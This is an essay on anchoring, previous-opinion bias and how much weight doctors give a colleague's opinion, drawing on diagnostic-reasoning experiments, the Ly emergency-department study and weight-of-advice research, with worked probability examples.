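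The evidence for exposure suspicion bias is more concrete. In one study of 36 children with thyroid cancer, routine questions and records showed that 28 per cent had earlier received radiation, and an intensive search raised the figure to 47 per cent. In another study, of 22 cases, it rose from none to half. The error would come from searching so hard only among children with cancer, even though the searchers may well have been right about every child.

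Expectation bias is the closest of the three to anchoring on a number. Sackett cites a study by Day, Maddern and Wood (1968) that compared fetal heart rates hospital staff had counted by ear with electronic recordings. When the true rate was abnormally high or low, staff tended to report a figure closer to normal.

If counting by ear is inaccurate, leaning towards the usual rate can reduce the average error, because most babies' hearts are normal and an odd count is often a miscount. But staff listen to the heart to find the abnormal ones, and the habit does harm in those cases. A similar problem arises when a doctor relies on a colleague who is usually right.

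### A name without evidence

Sackett wanted a fuller catalogue of biases, and volunteered to work on it. Each entry would have a useful definition, a published example showing the size and direction of the effect, and a description of how to prevent it, though his own entry on previous opinion has only the definition.

He also gives an example of proper evidence. In 1946, Joseph Berkson argued that two unrelated conditions can seem linked among hospital patients if having both makes admission more or less likely. Sackett and his colleagues tested this more than thirty years later with household interviews. Among 2,784 people in the general population, the odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints was 1.06, or almost no link. Among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months, it was 4.06. Only five of these 257 had both conditions, so the second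 figure is imprecise, but the comparison shows the bias's direction and rough size.

Sackett does not cite an earlier experiment on the influence of a previous opinion. In 1968, the psychologist Maurice Temerlin played clinicians a recorded interview in which an actor portrayed a mentally healthy man. Some had first heard a prestigious colleague remark that the man seemed neurotic but was actually quite psychotic. Of the 25 psychiatrists who heard this, 15 diagnosed a psychosis, and none of the clinicians in the comparison groups did. The experiment shows that a respected colleague's false opinion can change a diagnosis. As with the simulated heart attack, it can't show whether relying on such colleagues is generally a mistake, because the opinion was always wrong.

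In 2017, researchers at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, which Sackett founded, began to build the catalogue of biases he had proposed, according to the Catalogue of Bias. Nunan recalls in *Better late than never* that as a teacher he would have liked a list of biases with real examples, and then found that Sackett had proposed one. Aronson (2025), in *When I use a word... Lists of biases and a catalogue*, counts 67 biases in the catalogue so far, out of about 150 that he considers worth listing.

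The Catalogue of Bias entry *Previous opinion bias* does not supply the missing evidence, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a doctor asks a colleague to examine a patient's heart and adds that he thinks there is a murmur. The editors call the impact of the bias "hard to determine" and cite only Sackett's 1979 article. The entry's automatic feed for relevant research from the medical database PubMed shows no matches.

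The feed is empty partly because few other researchers use the name. Several teams have since run trials in which doctors see a colleague's diagnosis, but they use other names for the influence. The editors could fill much of the entry from these trials.

Catalogue of Bias also suggests asking a colleague an open question such as "Could you examine this patient – I need a second opinion". This would limit the first doctor's influence, but it also withholds information. A colleague who knows where to listen for a faint murmur may be more likely both to hear a real one and to imagine one. Catalogue of Bias cites no study that compares these effects.

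### The McMaster articles on clinical disagreement

Sackett's department at McMaster published more practical advice in 1980, in two articles in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* called "Clinical disagreement". The first covered how often doctors disagree and why, and the second covered how to avoid disagreement. The department traced disagreements to the doctor, the patient and the examination. A doctor's senses vary, a patient's blood pressure changes from hour to hour, and a noisy ward makes it hard to hear a heartbeat. One cause on the doctor's side was being trapped by prior expectation, which largely overlaps with two entries in Sackett's catalogue.

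Measuring disagreement is less simple than counting how often two doctors agree, because some agreement occurs by chance. Two doctors who each recommend surgery for a random 45 per cent of children would agree about

0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.505

or half of them. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

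If the two doctors agreed on 80 per cent of the children, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the formula assumes the doctors judged independently. If the second doctor copied the first, kappa would be 1 even though the second opinion added no information.

Several of the McMaster remedies protect this independence. The department advised doctors to ask colleagues to examine the patient, and someone to interpret the test results, without telling them what the first doctor had found. It also advised doctors to record evidence separately from inference. If a referral letter lists "sudden breathlessness, pulse 110, one swollen calf" rather than only "probable pulmonary embolism", the next doctor can reach a different conclusion from the writer's.

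Separating evidence from inference is the more attractive remedy for a second opinion, because the second doctor keeps the first one's observations. Some of the first doctor's influence remains, since a doctor who suspects an embolism will look at the calves and may not record how the heart sounded. *Problems in the handling of clinical and research evidence by medical practitioners*, a related paper from McMaster, also argues that set strategies for reducing observer error can improve the collection of evidence. That is plausible, but showing that blinding makes two opinions more independent would not show that it improves diagnoses.

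### How research on heuristics entered medicine

While the McMaster group was studying disagreement, psychologists were studying how doctors reason. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the most influential of these studies as *Medical Problem Solving* in 1978. They watched experienced physicians question actors playing patients, and asked the doctors to explain their thinking. The physicians thought of possible diagnoses within minutes, kept only a few in mind at a time, and used them to decide what to ask next.

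Elstein and colleagues found no dependable difference in reasoning between physicians whom their peers rated as outstanding and other physicians, though they had expected one. A physician's performance on one case was also a poor predictor of performance on another, which suggests that knowledge of the particular disease mattered more than general diagnostic skill. A common mistake was to treat findings as support for a favoured diagnosis when they had no bearing on it.

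Early diagnoses therefore look less like a bad habit than the medical definitions of anchoring suggest. Physicians need some idea of what may be wrong before they can choose useful questions, and both good and ordinary diagnosticians formed one quickly. The mistake with irrelevant findings does resemble holding on to a diagnosis too long. But Elstein and colleagues did not give different physicians different starting diagnoses for the same patient, so they could not measure how much the starting diagnosis influenced them.

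Don Detmer, Dennis Fryback and Kevin Gassner tested one of Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics more directly in *Heuristics and Biases in Medical Decision-Making* (1978). They asked surgeons to estimate the death rate among all surgical patients at their hospital. Surgeons in high-mortality specialties gave estimates more than twice as high as those in low-mortality specialties. The usual explanation is availability, the heuristic of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Insufficient adjustment could also explain the result if surgeons started from the death rate in their own specialty and moved too little towards the hospital's. However, the researchers did not randomly assign surgeons to specialties or give them an anchor.

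David Eddy brought a different error to wide attention in a 1982 chapter, *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*. He described a woman with a breast lump whose doctor puts the chance of cancer at 1 per cent. Her mammogram is positive. Mammograms detect 79.2 per cent of cancers, but 9.6 per cent of women with harmless lumps also test positive. The probability that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.792) / (0.01 × 0.792 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.077

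or about 8 per cent. Eddy reported that around 95 out of 100 physicians put it at about 75 per cent. He thought they had confused the chance of a positive test in a woman with cancer with the chance of cancer in a woman with a positive test.

Someone who starts at 79.2 per cent and adjusts a little might also answer 75 per cent. Eddy's explanation is more natural, since it shows why physicians would start from that number. He had asked only an informal sample and gave few details of it, so the figure of 95 is not a reliable estimate for the profession. The error still matters for second opinions, because a first doctor who makes it may pass on "probably cancer" when the evidence warrants only further tests.

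The clearest early test of anchoring among clinicians came from psychotherapy. In *Anchoring and publicity effects in clinical judgment* (1983), Myrna Friedlander and Steven Stockman gave clinicians accounts of a series of interviews with a client. The most disturbing information appeared near the beginning for some clinicians and near the end for others. Since everyone eventually had the same facts, any difference in their final judgements had to come from the order. They found that order affected judgements of a moderately disturbed client but not of a severely disturbed one.

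This is mixed support at best. Very serious symptoms may be hard to underrate whenever they appear, or the one positive result may have been due to chance. In *Preventing anchoring errors in clinical judgment* (1984), Friedlander and Susan Phillips looked for a remedy. But in 1990, Michael Ellis and colleagues were still asking in a paper's title whether such errors were a "Type I error", the statistical term for a false positive. Even a solid order effect would show only how clinicians weigh early facts, not how they weigh a colleague's conclusion.

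By the late 1980s, researchers had thoroughly measured disagreement between doctors and had shown that doctors make some of the errors Tversky and Kahneman described. Temerlin had shown that a colleague's remark can change a psychiatric diagnosis. But there was little evidence that clinicians anchor on early information, and outside psychiatry the case for previous opinion bias, which Sackett had named, rested only on his own experience.

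Jerome Kassirer and Richard Kopelman named more kinds of error in *Cognitive errors in diagnosis* (1989). They collected examples of mistaken reasoning and sorted them by the stage at which they occurred: thinking of possible diagnoses, framing the problem, gathering and interpreting information, or checking the final diagnosis. Premature closure belongs to the last stage. The classification gave teachers a way to discuss what had gone wrong in a case, but a collection of errors can't show how common each kind is, or how often the same habits of reasoning lead to the right answer.

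A colleague's opinion can affect more than one of these stages. A referral for "pulmonary embolism" may lead the next doctor to think of an embolism, and may also determine which tests the doctor orders and how soon the doctor feels sure. Under Kassirer and Kopelman's scheme, these would be separate errors, even though they all come from the referral.

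## Holding on to one's own first diagnosis

The stages Kassirer and Kopelman used to sort errors also apply to a doctor working alone. For example, an emergency doctor might be about to see a 72-year-old man with long-standing heart failure who is now short of breath. The triage nurse has written "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). The doctor suspects that the heart failure has got worse, orders tests, reads the results and decides on a treatment. If the man actually has a pulmonary embolism, the doctor could go wrong at any of these steps. The evidence that an early idea causes the mistake is stronger for some steps than for others.

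### The first idea

Pelaccia and colleagues found that emergency physicians formed a quarter of their diagnostic hypotheses before they met the patient, and most of them within the first five minutes. Early hypotheses are often right. In a study by Gruppen and colleagues, primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis in 78 per cent of cases from the patient's main complaint alone. Sticking with a first diagnosis is therefore a fairly good policy on average, which makes it hard to tell from a single case whether a doctor who kept a wrong diagnosis was biased or unlucky.

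A slight change in how someone presents a case can change which diagnosis a doctor puts first. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* reports that emergency physicians more often put pulmonary embolism at the top of their list when the case was framed to suggest it. Time pressure made no detectable difference. But a doctor who puts one diagnosis first can still test for the others on the list.

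### Whether early information counts for more

George Bergus, Gretchen Chapman and Arthur Elstein tested whether family physicians give more weight to facts they learn early in a case (a primacy effect) or late in it (a recency effect), and repeatedly found a recency effect. If doctors anchor on what they learn first, they should show a primacy effect instead.

In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1995) gave physicians the case of a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new, temporary neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. The cause could have been a brain tumour or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Some physicians learned about the past illness at the start and others at the end. Those who learned about it at the start considered it much less significant. Both groups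 made their largest error in estimating the prior probability of disease. They were better at judging the test's accuracy and at revising their opinion after the result, even though anchoring should have made them revise too little.

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found the same recency effect among more and less experienced physicians. The effect also didn't depend on whether physicians gave a probability after every fact or only at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn's theory had predicted that early facts would dominate when people gave a single final judgement.

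The largest of these experiments used a more routine case, a young woman with pain on urinating. *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998) reports 315 usable replies from 400 randomly chosen family physicians. The woman's history and examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. The physicians were split into two groups, and both put the chance of infection at about 68 per cent after learning only her main complaint. The group that then read the laboratory results last, after the history and examination, finished at 50.9 per cent, and the group that read them first finished at 59.1 per cent.

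Order should not matter here, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio:

final odds = initial odds × LR₁ × LR₂

Swapping the order of the two likelihood ratios does not change the correct answer. The first group's average odds fell from about 2.1 to 1.0, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of 0.5 for all the evidence. The second group's fell to 1.4, which implies a ratio of about 0.7. The inconsistency is real but small, and few doctors would treat a patient differently at 51 per cent than at 59 per cent.

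Not every experiment found recency. In *The effect of presentation order in clinical decision making* (1997), Cunnington and colleagues wrote ten cases that supported two diagnoses equally, such as pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. Each case listed all the evidence for one diagnosis before any for the other. Clinicians tended to favour the diagnosis whose evidence came first.

LeBlanc (2000), in *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, suggests a way to reconcile these results. Each of Cunnington's facts supported only one diagnosis, so a clinician who was already satisfied could discount the later ones. But a history of lung cancer changes the meaning of everything the physician has read so far. This explanation fits the cancer case better than the urinary one, in which the late laboratory results simply pointed the other way.

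The experiments on order are a serious problem for any claim that doctors generally give too much weight to whatever they learn first. But the researchers gave every physician all the facts. An emergency doctor has to decide which facts to collect, so one who would take a positive scan seriously may never order the scan.

### Which tests the doctor orders

Ly and colleagues' study of breathless veterans with heart failure is the best evidence on this step, because it records what doctors did for real patients. They used records from 104 Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018, and left out patients who had recently collected anticoagulants, since those drugs make an embolism much less likely. The triage note mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits and not in the other 103,627.

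The comparison adjusts for differences in the patients' age, other illnesses and vital signs. It is also between visits to the same physician, so the results cannot be due to cautious doctors happening to work with particular nurses.

| Outcome after adjustment | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
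| Time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Ly and colleagues conclude that doctors anchored on heart failure and so diagnosed embolisms later. The pattern fits this conclusion well, because doctors did more to confirm the diagnosis in the note and less to look for a different one. The note also gave doctors little new information, since every patient's record already contained the diagnosis of heart failure.

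The nurses did not write these notes at random, and the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure differed from the others in ways that affect how likely an embolism seems, as Walsh-Blackmore points out in a commentary for JournalFeed, a site that summarises research for emergency physicians. Only 13.7 per cent of them had a fast heart rate, compared with 21.2 per cent of the other patients. They were also more likely to have been in hospital with worsening heart failure in the previous year (43.6 against 25.5 per cent). A doctor who saw a slower pulse and a recent hospital stay for heart failure would have good reason to think of the heart first.

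Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and a smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results. Unrecorded differences would have to matter more than the recorded ones to explain the whole gap. This is possible, because the records covered only four of the seven items in the usual checklist for embolism risk and did not show whether a patient was coughing blood or had signs of a clot in the leg. The delay of 15.5 minutes is less certain than the gap in testing. Before adjustment it was 8.3 minutes, with an interval that just includes zero, and it concerns only the minority of patients whom doctors tested.

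Patients who blamed their heart may also have told the doctor so directly. If so, an early explanation would still have influenced the testing, but rewording the notes would not help.

The difference in emergency diagnoses is based on very few patients. Among patients whose note mentioned heart failure, doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in two, an unadjusted rate of 0.05 per cent. One more diagnosis would have raised that rate by half. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed 43 embolisms in this group, so they had caught about 5 per cent of them at the first visit. Among the other patients, they caught 231 of 1,081, or 21 per cent. At that rate, they would have caught about nine of the 43. Chance alone would produce two or fewer only about three times in a thousand, so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

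Calling a later diagnosis delayed also assumes that the embolism was present at the first visit. Ly and colleagues make this assumption, but some clots may have formed later, for instance during a hospital stay. Others may never have been diagnosed because nobody looked for them. The 30-day figures count only diagnosed embolisms, so they could overstate or understate how many the doctors missed.

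The test results raise another doubt about anchoring. If the note made doctors too reluctant to test, they should have tested only the patients who seemed most likely to have an embolism, and found one in a larger share of them. Instead, they found two embolisms in about 360 patients tested, or one in 180, compared with about one in 60 in the other group. The comparison is weak because doctors found only two embolisms in the group with the note, and Walsh-Blackmore notes that doctors also order some of these tests for other reasons, but it does not point towards anchoring.

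Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Walsh-Blackmore thinks the problem is how doctors respond to the information, not that nurses provide it. Researchers could settle this quite easily by hiding the mention of heart failure in a random half of visits until the doctors had examined the patient.

### What the doctor sees

Even after ordering the right tests and examining the patient, a doctor still has to interpret the findings. LeBlanc's thesis tested whether a suggested diagnosis changes the signs that people report. She showed head-and-shoulders photographs of eight patients to 20 medical students and later to 20 family medicine residents (doctors in specialist training). Most were textbook pictures chosen because they showed a disease clearly. Each came with a short history and a tentative diagnosis, which was either correct or a plausible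 alternative.

| Signs reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the correct diagnosis, students | 49% | 35% |
| Signs of the correct diagnosis, residents | 53% | 40% |
| Signs of the wrong diagnosis, students | 6% | 27% |
| Signs of the wrong diagnosis, residents | 8% | 24% |

According to two experienced specialists in internal medicine, the photographs did not show signs of the wrong diagnosis, so people who reported those signs had misread something else. For example, students who expected liver cancer were more likely to call a man's tanned skin jaundice, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. Residents did no better than students, but most had less than a year and a half of training since medical school.

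Part of this effect may come from LeBlanc's instructions. Before listing every important sign, participants had to look for the features that would have led to the tentative diagnosis. People who do this will find more of those features than a doctor who only has a diagnosis in mind. The diagnosis also came from the experimenter, so the results apply to a doctor's own diagnosis only if people treat a suggested diagnosis the same way as their own.

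Experienced doctors are susceptible too. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists difficult chest films with invented histories. The histories changed both the diagnoses and the features the radiologists reported. LeBlanc describes a similar result for cardiologists reading electrocardiograms. But having the right diagnosis in mind can also help doctors notice signs they would otherwise miss. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, experts and students often missed signs clearly visible in photographs, and both groups diagnosed about 20 per cent more accurately when someone described the signs to them.

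LeBlanc next tested whether hearing the right diagnosis corrects the misreading. Another 20 students saw the photograph with one diagnosis, and then learned of the other before listing the signs. Among those who started with the wrong diagnosis, 35 per cent of final diagnoses were correct, compared with about 7 per cent when LeBlanc had never mentioned the right one. But they still reported 21 per cent of the signs that were not there, only slightly fewer than the 27 per cent in the first experiment. The students changed their minds about the disease more readily than about what they had seen. When LeBlanc told them afterwards what the photographs showed, some reacted with disbelief.

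This weakens one of the McMaster remedies, recording evidence separately from inference. If a doctor who suspects liver disease writes "jaundiced" in the notes, the entry looks like an observation that anyone would have made. The next reader cannot know that it depended on the suspected diagnosis.

### How the doctor weighs new findings

Doctors who agree on a finding may still disagree about what it means. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, gave 84 family physicians the case of a patient whose symptoms could have come from his heart or a pulled muscle. The heart problem could have killed him, so the physicians should at least have considered it. Forty-seven of them diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of these sent the patient home with painkillers. They had asked for less information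 and spent less time on the case than the physicians who diagnosed a heart problem.

Kostopoulou and colleagues then interviewed 52 of the physicians about their reasoning. Those who had diagnosed a pulled muscle played down findings that the others had taken as signs of heart trouble. But the interviews came after the decision, so it is unclear whether these physicians discounted the findings at the time or were defending a diagnosis they had reached in some other way.

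In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2012), Kostopoulou, Keenan and others measured how far a physician's emerging diagnosis affects their judgement of neutral facts. They gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The opening facts favoured one diagnosis, and the next few favoured neither. The physicians rated how strongly each new fact supported either diagnosis. A separate group of 36 physicians rated the same facts in a jumbled order, so that they could not form a leading diagnosis. The difference between the two sets of ratings shows the size of the effect.

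Physicians shifted their ratings towards the diagnosis they already favoured, and the more strongly they believed it, the more they shifted. On a 21-point scale, the distortion averaged 1.8 points among those with up to ten years in practice and 1.0 among those with more. These shifts are small but could add up over a long consultation, because each one strengthens the belief that distorts the next.

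In the last case, facts that supported the rival diagnosis followed the neutral ones. Of the physicians who had initially leaned the way the researchers intended, 56 per cent kept their first diagnosis. Whether this shows stubbornness depends on how strong the contrary facts were. Two later experiments with the same cases provide a basis for judging that. Half the family doctors began with the facts for one diagnosis and half with the facts for the other, and all ended with the same information. If order made no difference, as many doctors should have ended up favouring the diagnosis whose facts they saw first as favouring its rival. Instead, about a third favoured the first diagnosis and 54 per cent favoured its rival.

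These doctors also distorted the neutral facts, mainly by underrating their support for the rival diagnosis. Yet the late evidence was strong enough to change their minds, as it was in most of the experiments on order. Such distortion therefore seems to matter most when no decisive evidence follows. For the man with heart failure, the danger is that the doctor will explain away a series of vague findings one by one, with no scan to contradict those explanations.

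### Stopping too soon

Premature closure, in which a doctor stops looking for other diagnoses too soon, is reputed to be the most common cause of diagnostic error. PSNet reports that about 75 per cent of diagnostic errors have a cognitive component. The two main components it names are collecting only enough information to form a first impression and keeping that impression as new information arrives.

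The best-known review of diagnostic mistakes is *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* by Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005). They collected 100 errors involving internists from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. The researchers examined the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and found faults in reasoning in 74 of the cases. Premature closure was the most common fault, and lack of knowledge was rare.

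Like Kassirer and Kopelman's collection, this one contains only errors, so it cannot show how often the same reasoning succeeds. If primary care physicians can name the correct disease from the main complaint in 78 per cent of cases, early stopping must be very common among correct diagnoses too. The term "premature closure" also comes close to just describing a missed diagnosis, because a doctor who never thinks of an embolism, for whatever reason, will necessarily stop before testing for one.

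Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may also see faults they would otherwise have overlooked. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested this with 37 physicians. Each read eight accounts of a doctor working through a case and used a checklist to mark the biases they saw. Half the accounts had endings implying that the diagnosis was right, and half that it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

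The physicians' agreement on which biases were present was also little better than chance, with a kappa between 0 and 0.044 for each bias. Graber and colleagues had more information than these physicians, including interviews, so their judgements may have been more consistent. But Graber's team knew that all 100 diagnoses were wrong, and Zwaan and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could have greatly increased the number of biases Graber's team found. Their figure of 74 per cent is best read as the share of errors in which someone could find fault with the reasoning afterwards.

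Doctors could still be prone to anchoring even though other doctors cannot recognise it in a written account. The experiments on signs and on neutral facts avoid this problem because they compare groups instead of relying on anyone's opinion of what went wrong.

Geoffrey Norman, a McMaster researcher who worked with LeBlanc and Zwaan, argues that missing knowledge explains more errors than bias does. He points out that senior residents and practising clinicians usually make fewer errors than junior residents, and that quick diagnoses are, if anything, more often correct than slow ones. If errors came mainly from hasty intuition, slow diagnoses should be more accurate. He also cites Zwaan and other colleagues, who reviewed patient records from successive cases with and without errors. They found signs of insufficient knowledge but no evidence that biases had caused the errors.

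The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks, because doctors take longer over hard cases and also get more of them wrong. Norman partly answers this problem with experiments in which doctors were told either to go fast or to be thorough, and their accuracy did not differ. Errors are also hard to classify. A doctor who misses an embolism in a patient with heart failure may not know how often the two occur together, or may know but fail to think of it. Graber and colleagues would probably call the second a fault of reasoning, and perhaps the first as well.

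A misleading idea may also do the most harm to doctors who lack the knowledge to reject it. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an experiment in which 62 physicians first worked on some diseases and then diagnosed cases that looked similar but had other causes. Half of them knew more about the features that distinguish the diseases, although both halves had about the same clinical experience. Those who knew less mistakenly gave the earlier diagnoses more often, specifically in the cases designed to mislead them. The experiment tested availability bias, so it is only indirect evidence about anchoring.

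### Reflection and cognitive forcing

Testing a remedy can help distinguish the two explanations. If doctors improve after thinking again about the same facts, they must already have had the knowledge they needed.

Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues in Rotterdam developed a procedure called structured reflection. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis and lists the findings for and against it, then does the same for each alternative before making a final choice. In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012) compared this procedure with quick diagnosis. The 34 residents in the study each diagnosed four written cases with each method.

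Reflection increased the number of correct diagnoses from 58 to 71, or from 43 to 52 per cent. Specialists who did not know which method the residents had used also identified errors caused by a distracting feature, meaning a striking finding that suggests the wrong disease. For example, a patient with muscle weakness from an overactive thyroid may also take a statin, which can itself damage muscle. Reflection reduced these errors from 29 to 16. Because the specialists identified the distracting features after the experiment, their link to the errors is only an inference. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes a later experiment in which residents did worse on cases with such features added than on cases without them.

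The benefit over ordinary practice may be smaller, since the researchers told the residents in the comparison to hurry so that they could finish a word puzzle. Reflection also removed only about a sixth of the errors, as the residents made 78 wrong or incomplete diagnoses when they hurried and 65 when they reflected. Fifty medical students who followed the same procedure did not improve. Both results support Norman's view that knowledge matters more, although some of the remaining errors could come from biases that reflection does not overcome.

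The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes another trial, in which 36 physicians in their first or second year diagnosed cases that resembled ones they had just seen. Reflection again led to more correct diagnoses than fast judgement did. Like the method that helped German car dealers resist a suggested price, reflection makes people look for reasons against their first answer.

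Cognitive forcing relies on self-awareness instead. Teachers describe the common biases and give students a rule for each, such as always looking for a second abnormality after finding the first. In a controlled trial published in 2014, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues tested this training with medical students in emergency medicine. Students who took the course made no fewer errors on the test cases than those who did not. The physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' experiment could not agree on which biases affected someone else's reasoning, so it is not surprising that students failed to catch their own in time. However, the trial involved novices, and students did not benefit from reflection either.

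Naming the possible diagnoses for a doctor does not seem to be enough to weaken the influence of a suggested one. In *Limiting the playing field*, LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004) taught beginners to recognise ten diagnoses from electrocardiograms, then gave them new traces with a suggested diagnosis. They told some of the beginners that only three diagnoses were possible, and which three. The suggestion influenced the features these beginners reported as much as it did when all ten diagnoses were possible.

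Mamede's residents worked from written cases that already contained the findings, so they did not have to examine anyone or interpret a picture. Reflection could help them weigh those findings properly. It may help less when a doctor at the bedside has already mistaken a tan for jaundice, because the doctor would then list jaundice among the reasons for suspecting liver disease.

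## How much weight a colleague's opinion deserves and receives

A doctor who has mistaken a tan for jaundice may not notice the error by thinking again, but a colleague who examines the patient separately may avoid it. If the two disagree, the doctor must decide how far to move towards the colleague's view. Probability theory gives the right amount if the doctor knows how reliable the colleague is. Psychologists have measured how far people actually move, mostly by asking them to estimate things like ages and calories.

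### What the opinion is worth

Suppose a doctor examines a patient and puts the probability of a disease at 30 per cent. A colleague then says the patient has it. This colleague is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the disease is present, and so says "present" for 80 per cent of patients who have the disease and 20 per cent of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The doctor's odds were 30 to 70, and they become

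(30 / 70) × 4 ≈ 1.71

which is a probability of 63 per cent. The doctor should therefore go from thinking the disease unlikely to thinking it likely, purely because of what a colleague said. Someone who saw only the size of this shift might call it anchoring, but a doctor who stayed near 30 per cent would be making the error. If the colleague had said "absent", the ratio would have been 0.25 and the probability would have fallen to about 10 per cent.

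The answer is 63 per cent rather than 80 because the doctor already had reasons to think the disease unlikely. A doctor who adopted the colleague's 80 per cent would ignore the prior probability, as Eddy thought physicians did with mammograms.

The calculation also assumes that the colleague's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's own. In practice, both may have relied on the same misleading blood test. What matters then is how the colleague judges patients who look the same to the doctor. If the colleague says "present" for 60 per cent of such patients who have the disease and 40 per cent of those who don't, the ratio is only 1.5:

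(30 / 70) × 1.5 ≈ 0.64

This is a probability of 39 per cent. If the colleague merely repeats what the doctor said, the ratio is 1 and the doctor should stay at 30 per cent. The same opinion from the same colleague can therefore justify a large shift, a small one or none, depending on how the colleague reached it.

### Measuring how far people move

Most research on advice uses a design called the judge-adviser system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

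weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

Someone who first says 40, receives advice of 80 and finally answers 52 has moved 12 of the 40 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means averaging the two estimates, and 1 means adopting the advice. Unlike the anchoring index, which compares groups, the weight of advice can be calculated for each person, because the experimenter knows that person's first estimate.

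Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people different amounts of training on a task and then let them see advice. People took more advice from advisers who were more experienced than they were, which is sensible. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, and Harvey and Fischer thought they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for them. Politeness and fear of blame could also make a doctor follow a colleague, whether or not the colleague is right.

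Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Participants quickly judged how good an adviser was, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

This underweighting is one of the most consistent findings in the field. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight given to advice was 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.42, and signs of publication bias suggest that the true figure is somewhat lower. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. People's beliefs about the adviser predicted the weight better than the advice's actual accuracy did.

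The average weight people give to advice may not show how individuals responded. If four people out of ten adopt the advice and six ignore it, the average is 0.4, although nobody moved 40 per cent of the way. A newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, therefore separates the decision to ignore, adopt or compromise from the size of any compromise. It covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised, and they seldom adopted it outright. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a doctor often has to choose between two diseases and cannot compromise.

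### Whether 0.39 is too little

Researchers usually compare the weight of advice with 0.5, because averaging is the best way to combine two equally accurate, independent estimates. If the two differ in accuracy, and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight is

own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared error. An adviser whose typical error is half as large as one's own deserves a weight of 0.8, while one whose typical error is twice as large deserves 0.2. An average weight of 0.39 is thus too low for advice from an equal but too high for advice from someone much worse.

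*Context of advice* makes the related point that the correct weight differs between experiments, and that researchers and participants may disagree about what it is. If the adviser is an expert, even equal weighting gives the advice too little weight. The weight of 0.48 given to advisers who seemed good is close to the usual standard of equal weighting, but it may still be too low if those advisers knew much more than the participants.

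Giving the better estimate more weight can improve accuracy even when people do not know the exact weight it deserves. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculated that a rough attempt to do this is more accurate than a simple average over a sizeable range of differences in ability. The advantage over choosing one of the two estimates is even larger.

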